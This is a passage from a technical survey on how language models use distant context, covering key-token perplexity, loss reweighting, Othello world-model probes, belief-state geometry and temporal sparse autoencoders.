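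*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The phrase "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books" mentions the character Melquíades for the first time in about 10,000 tokens. A model with 8,000 tokens of context has a total loss of 30.3 nats on the phrase, and one with 32,000 has 27.3. The name and the apostrophe after it account for 2.4 nats of the 3-nat reduction, although they are only 5 of the 13 tokens. The probability of the first piece of the name, "Mel", rises from 0.8% to 2.3%. This is a clear benefit from distant text, but Vakilian and colleagues' sample would exclude "Mel", because a token with a probability of 2.3% cannot be a confident first choice.

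Minimal context length measures how much text would be enough to predict the next token, which may differ from the text the model actually uses. A model that can infer a story's setting from the last paragraph may still rely on the first one when both are available. A gain from distant text also doesn't show what kind of non-local information produced it. Scheibner and colleagues discuss two explanations for the slow fall in loss as context grows. Words may depend directly on particular words far back, or all the words may depend on a shared hidden property, which the model estimates more precisely as it reads more. They note that the second explanation would require text to be very predictable once that property is known, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a version of the second explanation by assuming that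 the slow part of the fall comes from remaining uncertainty about the text's effective grammar. On that account, long contexts help mainly by revealing a lasting property of the source, and the model does not have to retrieve any particular distant word.

### Finding the tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, score each token by its long-short difference,

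LSD(xₜ) = log p(xₜ | full context) − log p(xₜ | last K tokens).

They call xₜ a key token if this difference exceeds 2 and its full-context log-probability is above −2. Distant text must multiply the token's probability by at least 7.4 and bring it above 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context. Marta's "flour" is not a key token even with K = 32, because its probability only doubles. "Mel" fails both conditions.

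Fang and colleagues tested these criteria on LongEval, where a model must find the content of a given line in a long list. The answer tokens are known in this test, and the criteria separated them from the other tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2.

Long-context perplexity is perplexity averaged over the key tokens alone. When Fang and colleagues compared models, those with lower long-context perplexity tended to score higher on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents, with a correlation of −0.96. For ordinary perplexity the correlation was only −0.11, and on two other tests it was positive. A model can therefore have low ordinary perplexity and still be poor at using distant text.

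The new measure also has weaknesses. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) accepts that averaging over all tokens is one source of the problem, but argues that perplexity itself also tends to favour less confident predictors, especially in long contexts. Choosing better tokens does not remove that bias. A separate, capable model also has to choose the tokens, because when Fang and colleagues let each model select its own key tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones. The estimates also sometimes become extremely large when a text has few key tokens, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten.

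Researchers now also use long-context perplexity to track training progress. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts of 4,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000. They used Llama-3.1-8B to find tokens that are easier to predict with text from more than about 4,000 tokens back. Across 109 combinations of model size and training length, the loss on these tokens fell predictably as models grew and as either stage of training got longer. A model with 1.22 billion parameters was still improving on a separate long-context test after about 100 billion tokens of the second stage.

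Models also learn to use distant text late in training. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its loss at short contexts quickly approached the final value, while its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that the loss on an individual token typically drops within one short stretch of training. This drop comes early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, an order they describe as consistent with the length of the dependencies involved. A model with little training on long texts may therefore make short contexts look more sufficient than they are.

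### Giving those tokens more weight

If equal weighting hides the tokens that need distant text, giving those tokens more weight in the training loss should help models use distant text. Fang and colleagues multiply each token's loss by p(xₜ | full context) / p(xₜ | last K tokens), capped at 5. After 200 training steps on books, this raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on LongEval from 24% to 46% and its score on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, from 42.7 to 49.7. With another method of extending the context, the advantage on RULER shrank from 5.2 points after 50 steps to 0.7 after 200.

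Helm and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities, which also gives more weight to tokens that the long-context model has yet to learn. They extended Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Before any training on longer texts, the extended model scored 77.9 on RULER. Training with equal weights raised this to 89.9, and a scheme that ignored the lowest-scoring 80% of tokens reached 90.4. The corresponding LongBench scores were 38.2, 44.4 and 46.5. However, that scheme scored 60.2 on MMLU, a knowledge test with short questions, compared with 63.4 for equal weights. A milder version that kept 40% of tokens avoided this drop but had smaller gains on LongBench.

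Most of the improvement in these experiments came from training on long texts with the ordinary loss. Weighting all tokens equally may be inefficient, but the model still learned to use distant text.

Vakilian and colleagues instead correct for short-context bias when the model generates text, without changing its training. Their long-short distribution shift is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions from the last 32 tokens and from the full context, which is 0.29 in Marta's case. If it exceeds 0.1225, they take every token whose probability rises by at least 0.05 with the full context, multiply its probability by a constant, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Only "flour" qualifies in Marta's case, and a constant of 2 would raise its probability from 0.80 to 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.89.

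They tested this on questions about stories and other long passages, using four models and three datasets. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 1.2 to 9.6 points higher than with ordinary sampling in all eleven combinations tested. For Qwen2-7B on questions about stories, it rose from 33.6 to 38.5. An earlier method that adjusts every prediction did better in only one of the eleven.

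The correction only amplifies changes that the full context had already made to the model's predictions, so these models were retrieving something useful from the distant text but giving it too little weight. Part of the gain may instead come from less random sampling, because the correction boosts tokens that are already likely. Vakilian and colleagues generated five answers to each question, and the best of the five improved less than the average did. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the best answer got slightly worse for three of the four models.

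## Hidden states of games, simple processes and texts

Comparing a model's predictions with and without distant text shows which ones depend on that text, but not what the hidden states contain. To look in the hidden states for a lasting property of the text's source, researchers need to know its true value at every token. Natural text rarely has such labels, so most of this work uses board games and small artificial sources.

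### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, not the colours of the discs, and a disc placed on the third move may change colour several times before the fiftieth.

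In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising transcripts cannot explain this, because a second model, whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

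Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the hidden states of an untrained network. The untrained network's hidden states also preserve some information about the moves, so the higher error there shows that the probe was not working out the board by itself.

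To test whether the model uses the board encoded in its hidden states, Li and colleagues edited that board. They adjusted the hidden state at the latest move until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the next layer could otherwise restore the original disc using the unedited hidden states at earlier moves. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's top N predictions and counted each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. Over 1,000 edits, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without editing to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games contain no such boards, so the model could not have been recalling a similar position.

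Whether a nonlinear probe was needed depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. A linear probe was then right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for the original labels. The rules are the same for both players, so the model doesn't need to represent absolute colours. To recover them, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, which no linear function of those two features can compute.

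Linear directions make it possible to edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to flip a disc reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The model seems to find legal moves partly through a shortcut, which runs alongside the computation that uses the board. Nanda and colleagues found games in which, from about move 30, an early layer already gave all the legal moves correctly, although the full board became readable only in a later layer. This happened more often towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board in the endgame still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the model continues to use the board there.

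Later work extended the finding to other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout.

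### Boards that allow the same next moves

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model knows the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. Every column is a legal move until it is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 therefore predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any information about the board.

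Their own tests compare longer continuations. The compression test uses two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first sequence, and the model passes on that pair only if every token in them also has a probability above 0.01 after the second. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different boards, and the shortest continuations that are legal from one board but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

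Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello models, one trained on random legal games and one on championship games. They also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. A perfect model would score 1 on every test.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
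| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The Othello model that passes the new tests is the one whose board Li, Nanda and their colleagues edited, so the tests support the earlier finding for that model. The other three models each fail at least one test, even though their hidden states contain much of the relevant information. A nonlinear probe recovered 90.6% of the squares from the championship model, and a linear probe found the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-routes model and 99% in the random-walk model.

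The compression test is strict, so a low score can exaggerate how incoherent a model is. Suppose a model classifies 99% of tokens the same way after two sequences, and the disagreements are independent. Thirty continuations of 20 tokens would then all pass only 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% of the time. The random-walk model scored 100% when the test covered only the next token and 50% when it covered full continuations. In championship games, the order of the opening moves may also carry information about the players, which would give a good predictor grounds to predict different moves from the same board.

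Vafa and colleagues found stronger evidence against the championship model by replacing 10% of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random. Only 5% of its games then stayed legal to the end, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games. A model that worked out legal moves from the board should still produce them after an unusual move, so the championship model probably relies on patterns that hold only in skilled play.

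A second test examines how a trained model generalises to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) randomly labelled every Othello board in a collection 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled move sequences, recorded its predictions for other sequences, and repeated this with 100 random labellings. If the model generalises from the board, it should always make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and its predictions for two that lead to different boards should agree only by chance. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

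Training on Othello therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same. The boards it merged tended to have the same legal next moves. All five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested made more similar predictions for pairs of boards with the same legal next moves than for other pairs of different boards, and the difference was statistically significant. This fits the theoretical result that a model can merge such states in its final layer without increasing its loss.

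The model evidently still has much of the full board available, even though it merges boards in this test. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the same transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier training. The answer depends on every disc, including those that have no effect on the next move. But after only a hundred examples of a new task, the model tends to generalise from the legal moves rather than the full board.

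A transformer with 109 million parameters predicted the positions of orbiting planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One plausible reason is that a planet's last few positions nearly determine its next one, so inferring the masses would barely improve next-token prediction.

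### Belief states as points in a triangle

The moves of a game determine the board completely, but text usually leaves some uncertainty about its source. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and looked inside them for belief states, the probabilities of the source's internal states. With these sources, they could compute the correct beliefs after every token.

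One of these sources, called Mess3, has three internal states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version used for a follow-up in *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), the source stays in the same state between tokens with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own token with probability 0.85. If the three states start out equally likely, one A raises the probability of the first state to 85%, and a second A raises it to 97%. If the second token is B instead, the probabilities of the first, second and third states become 36%, 59% and 5%.

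Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one of the three states. Each token has its own rule for moving the points, which maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one of the corners. Longer sequences produce copies within copies, so the points form a fractal. The theory predicts an intricate shape that a researcher would be unlikely to find in the hidden states by accident.

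Shai and colleagues took the final-layer hidden state h for every possible input, with 64 entries each, and fitted a linear map

b ≈ Wh + c

to the correct belief states b by minimising the squared error. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the same procedure placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so a linear map cannot produce the fractal from just any set of 64-entry vectors.

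This result alone does not show that the model represents more than its next-token prediction, because in the version of Mess3 above, as in the alarm example, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state. If the first state has probability p, the next token is A with probability 0.11 + 0.66p, and the same formula holds for the other two states and their tokens.

Their second source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. Suppose a reader knows that the first bit of a new triple has just appeared. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the third depends on both. "The first bit was 0" and "the first bit was 1" are therefore different belief states with the same next-token prediction.

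This source has 36 belief states, and a linear map again recovered them from the transformer. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the true belief states explained nearly all the variation in distances between the recovered states (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions explained much less (R² = 0.31). The map worked only when the researchers joined the hidden states from all the layers into one vector. The final layer represented the belief states poorly, but those in earlier layers are still available to later positions.

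Emneby and colleagues tested whether editing the recovered beliefs changes the output. In Shai and colleagues' network for Mess3, they moved the hidden state just before the output along the probe's directions, so that it should represent a different belief. They then compared the model's prediction with the correct one for that belief. With ordinary least-squares regression, the kind of probe that found the fractal, the edits hardly changed the output, and the predictions had an average squared error of 0.214. A probe using ridge regression, which penalises large weights, had about 40 times larger error in reading the beliefs, but the prediction error after editing fell to 0.002.

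The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, a probe fitted to n examples has the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which the hidden states barely vary can get a huge weight because of a tiny correlation with the target, even if the network makes no use of it. Some of the fine detail in an unpenalised probe's reading may therefore come from directions that do not affect the output. The successful edits also have a limited meaning, because in Mess3 changing the belief amounts to changing the next-token prediction. They do not show that a model uses distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

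Some sources have a more compact summary than a list of probabilities for their internal states. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* describes experiments with three sources, one of which follows the rules of quantum mechanics. A short vector summarises everything in that source's past that helps predict its output, although no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce the same output. In transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, a single linear map recovered this vector from the hidden states. The hidden states matched it far better than they matched approximations that depend on only a fixed number of recent tokens. The networks therefore learned to track information from beyond a short window, and they did not have to represent it as a list of probabilities.

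*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the way transformers build the geometry of belief states by moving information within the space of possible beliefs.

These experiments provide little evidence about memory for distant text. Shai and colleagues' sources had three to five internal states and two or three possible tokens, and in Mess3 the last few tokens contain most of the available information about the current state. Emneby and colleagues used sequences of at most eight tokens. The results are evidence that next-token training can teach a model to estimate a hidden source, and sometimes to carry information about tokens beyond the next one.

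### A known variable in ordinary-looking text

Natural text has many hidden properties at once, and nobody can compute the correct beliefs about all of them. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding one known property to text that a language model writes. Google's Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions at every token. The directions were eight unrelated features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Jerpelea arranged the eight directions in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average.

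Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on these documents alone. Each token gives only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about which direction is active, but identifying one of eight equally likely directions takes ln 8 ≈ 2.1 nats, so the model has to combine evidence from many tokens. For comparison, Jerpelea computed the beliefs of an ideal observer that knows the switching probabilities and how each direction changes Gemma's output.

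A linear probe on the new model's hidden states recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's highest-valued direction was the active one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% expected from guessing.

Most of this performance does not depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the active direction could switch to any of the other seven, and its hidden states still gave an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. The difference of 0.08 seems to come from learning which switches are likely. The difference disappeared when the test covered only the text before the first switch, where learning the likely switches does not help.

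This is a more realistic test than a source with three tokens, but the property is still fairly local. A direction lasts for about 20 tokens, so a classifier that sees only the most recent 32 might do almost as well as the probe. The evidence also comes only from probes, and no intervention tested whether the model uses these beliefs. Jerpelea cites one related case in which a language model pretrained on real text read a series of numbers from a normal distribution, tracked their mean and variance, and adapted when these changed.

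Jerpelea also describes how a model's memory of recent text can be mistaken for a map of hidden structure. The average hidden states for the eight directions appeared to lie on a ring, in the right order. But just after a switch, a hidden state may retain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Including such tokens makes the averages for neighbouring directions more alike, which produces a ring even if the model has not learned one. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main axes of variation. A targeted search still found it in another plane, which accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, so the ring was real but much less prominent than it first seemed.

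### Graphs described only in the prompt

In all these experiments, the model learned about its source during training, but a language model may also meet a structure for the first time in its prompt. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. They recorded the words visited on a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B. Any neighbour of the latest word is a good next prediction.

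For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states from its occurrences among the latest 50 tokens, and plotted the averages along their two main axes of variation. After 1,400 tokens, the averages from a late layer formed a recognisable grid. In another test, the prompt listed pairs of neighbours from a ring of ten words. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as in the prompt.

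To measure this without relying on plots, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. As the prompt grew longer, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues also compared the model's accuracy with that of a simple strategy that remembers which words it has seen. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, a pattern that the strategy did not reproduce.

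The new structure does not always replace the old one. When the prompt used the days of the week in a scrambled order, their usual circle still occupied the two main axes, and the prompt's order appeared in the third and fourth. In a preliminary test by Park and colleagues, changing the hidden states along the main axes also affected the model's ability to name a valid neighbour.

However, part of the grid could have the same local cause as Jerpelea's first ring. In a random walk, the word just before "apple" is always one of its neighbours. If each hidden state keeps some information about the previous word, the averages for neighbouring words will move closer together even if the model doesn't represent the grid as a whole.

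Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use these structures. They tested Gemma 3 at three sizes, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B. The words lay on a grid or a line of 16 or 25 positions. In one version, the model's own reply began with the walk, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the model's answer. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, although the structure was at least as clear in their hidden states.

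Copying, as in the A B C example, could explain this gap, because it lets a model continue a walk without a map. Formatting tokens disrupt copying because the latest token is no longer a word from the walk.

Their second experiment required the model to use the structure for a different task. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as "from each word, go two steps down the grid", and then a new word to apply it to. On the 4×4 grid, models answered correctly about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, this is little better than the 33% expected from naming a random word that had appeared next to the given one. The two-step result is more impressive, because the two words never appear side by side in the walk and a random choice among the 16 words would be right only 6% of the time. On the larger grid and on the lines, the models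 generally did poorly.

When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75% right on the 4×4 grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The process may have failed when the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, because their hidden states then reflected the grid less faithfully than they had during the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning that a probe can find them but the model mostly cannot use them for another task. The two-step result suggests that they are not entirely inert.

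Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can represent the structure in that text as well as in their hidden states. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Some of them did much better than the smaller models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt described the grid explicitly, the two Gemini models given this test answered almost perfectly, so they had struggled to work out the grid from the walk or to use what they had worked out.

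## Whether tools for finding features exaggerate locality

A probe can find only a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Researchers often survey hidden states without choosing one by using a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own dictionary of features. In language models, many of these features respond only to a particular token or phrase. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) mention one for "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" and found dozens more for the word "the" in a public dictionary of features.

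One possible explanation is that the model represents little else, which would fit the short minimal context lengths of most tokens. Another is that the tool treats every token as independent and so misses information that persists from one token to the next. Bhalla and colleagues think the second is more likely.

### What a standard sparse autoencoder learns

From a hidden state x, a sparse autoencoder computes

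f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and σ sets all but the largest activations to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over tokens. Bhalla and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 features for layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 20 features active at each token.

This loss ignores the order of the hidden states. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that the features at one position are statistically independent of those at other positions, and that the typical number of active features stays the same throughout a text.

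These assumptions still allow persistent features. Each hidden state includes information that attention has brought in from earlier text, so a dictionary could have a feature for "this passage is about a flood" that is active at every token. But that feature would take up one of the about 20 active features allowed at each token, and it would have to reduce the reconstruction error more than a feature specific to the current word. A dictionary can therefore consist mostly of token-level features even if the hidden states contain lasting information.

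Lubana and colleagues tested both assumptions on two language models, and neither held. Hidden states varied along more dimensions late in a text than early on, so a fixed number of features may be too few for late positions. Hidden states at different positions were also strongly related, with combinations of the previous 500 explaining up to 80% of the variance of the current one. By comparison, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector with 2,304 entries, the size of Gemma 2 2B's hidden states.

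However, similar hidden states are not proof of memory, since the model may infer the same topic from nearby words each time.

### Adding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues assume that meaning changes slowly along a text, while grammar and word choice change quickly. Their temporal sparse autoencoder reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and leaves 80% for low-level ones. Its reconstruction loss has two terms,

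‖x − x̂(high-level features only)‖² + ‖x − x̂(all features)‖².

The high-level features must reconstruct as much of the hidden state as they can on their own, and the low-level features reconstruct the rest. The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, an existing method with the same nested design, served as a baseline.

The new part is a contrastive loss on the high-level features. Training takes a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. If zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the high-level activations at the two tokens of pair i, and s is their cosine similarity, the loss for that pair is

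−log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ],

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. Suppose a batch has four pairs, and a token's features have a similarity of 0.9 with its neighbour's and 0.1 with those from each of the other three texts. The first expression is then 0.85. If the high-level features were identical everywhere, it would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The loss therefore favours features that agree within a text and differ between texts. It uses no labels for topic or grammar.

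### What the probes found

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the features encode by training probes on the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, the knowledge test. The probes predicted the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some could use only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features. Temporal autoencoders did clearly better than standard and Matryoshka autoencoders on subject and source question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and another collection of web text.

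The low-level features alone were enough to identify parts of speech, although they were trained only to reconstruct what the high-level features had missed. The Matryoshka autoencoder had almost all the information for all three tasks in the first 20% of its dictionary, so nesting alone does not separate topic from grammar.

Bhalla and colleagues also trained probes on the raw hidden states. These probes test more directly what the model represents, because they don't depend on the autoencoder. In two-dimensional plots, the raw hidden states showed a mixture of subject, source question and part of speech, while the autoencoder's high-level features grouped mainly by subject and question. The autoencoder cannot have added that information, because its contrastive loss compares neighbouring tokens only during training, and afterwards it computes its features from one hidden state at a time.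 If a probe can read the subject from those features, the subject was already in that hidden state. This is good evidence against the idea that hidden states contain only token-level information.

This is weaker evidence that the model carries information forward from distant tokens, because nearby words may be enough to reveal the subject. The last 20 tokens of a question about European history may well name a treaty or a king. Bhalla and colleagues compared the features with other dictionaries and with raw hidden states, but not with a classifier that sees only the nearest words. The source-question test has the same problem, since tokens near each other in one question share most of their recent context.

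Stronger evidence comes from a text that joined four unrelated passages, including a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*. Most of the leading features changed when the passage changed, but some stayed active in later passages. Nearby words cannot easily explain that, so the model may have retained something from the earlier passages. This is one example, and no test measured how often this happens.

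### How smooth the features are

Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by finding each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state:

maxₜ |fₜ − fₜ₋₁| / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖.

They averaged this measure over features and texts, and lower scores mean smoother features. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) later trained temporal autoencoders on the same layers of the same two models and applied the same measure.

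| Model and study | Temporal: high-level | Temporal: low-level | Temporal: all | Matryoshka: all | Standard: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160M, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

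In the original results, the temporal dictionary as a whole was hardly smoother than the others. The contrastive loss mainly sorted smoother features into the high-level group and less smooth features into the low-level group. Luo and colleagues reproduced this sorting on Gemma but found the reverse on Pythia.

The result also depends on how one measures smoothness. The appendix to *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* gives the ratio of fast to slow variation in Gemma's features. Fourier analysis gave a ratio of 0.75 for the temporal autoencoder's high-level features and 0.77 for the matching 20% of the Matryoshka dictionary, which was trained without a contrastive loss. Wavelet analysis gave 3.85 and 7.94, respectively.

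Even a large difference would be weak evidence about the language model, because the contrastive loss trains high-level features to agree between neighbouring tokens. A more useful test is whether smoother features are also more informative. In one experiment on Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random one from the previous 25 or so, instead of the one just before it. The high-level features stayed equally smooth. Probes using five features became 11 percentage points better at identifying the source question, 10 points worse at part of speech and 2 points worse at subject. Rewarding agreement over a longer stretch thus made the features more specific to a passage, but not more informative about its general subject.

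### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose a different tool, temporal feature analysis, which splits each hidden state into two parts:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ).

Here D is a shared dictionary and pₜ is the predictable part, which an attention module computes as a weighted combination of encoded earlier hidden states. The new part, nₜ, is a sparse code for the rest. The method assumes that only the new part is independent from one token to the next. The attention weights depend on the current hidden state, so "predictable" doesn't quite mean that the module forecasts xₜ.

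On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed hidden states about as well as standard sparse autoencoders. To see what each part of the method captures, Lubana and colleagues divided the variation in the hidden states into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each half. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and about 0.54 with the fast half, so they captured fast changes more closely but also captured slow ones.

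In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Codes from standard autoencoders showed little similarity even within an event. Some of the similarity between neighbours comes from the module's design, since it averages over past tokens and two adjacent tokens have almost the same past. But an ordinary running average would blur the boundaries between events, so the match with the story's structure suggests the hidden states also contain information about which event is under way.

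The predictable code also captured relations between words in short sentences. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, although readers at first take "the old man" as a phrase. The predictable code linked the words according to the correct reading, while standard features reflected the misleading one. This is evidence that the code represents sentence structure as well as word identity, but the sentence is only five words long.

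The size of the predictable part can be misleading. On web text, it made up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length, but alone it explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. A large component that is nearly the same in every hidden state would produce this pattern, because it would be easy to predict from the past but would contain little information about the particular text.

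Luo and colleagues also retrained this method and got worse reconstructions than its developers had. This may be partly because they used a different layer and half as much training data. On Gemma, the method explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a standard autoencoder, even though its attention module added more than a billion parameters.

### Memory in the model and memory in the tool

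Standard sparse autoencoders can be used to look for persistence without training for it. Luo and colleagues measured how much later hidden states still pointed in a feature's direction after it became active, compared with the average for that direction. They did this in ordinary documents and in text made by joining sentences from different documents.

In ordinary documents, the signal was still above its average level after 512 tokens. It faded roughly as τ⁻⁰·³² with distance τ, compared with about τ⁻⁰·⁹ in the mixed text. If these fits held exactly, the signal after 64 tokens would be about 26% of its value after one token in ordinary documents, but only 2% in mixed text. The original sentence is still in the model's context in both cases, but the following sentences continue its subject only in ordinary documents. Much of the persistence therefore seems to come from repeated evidence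 of the same subject in the text, rather than from the model retaining one sentence regardless of what follows.

Luo and colleagues then built an autoencoder with its own memory. Each feature has a state h that combines its previous value with the current activation a:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ.

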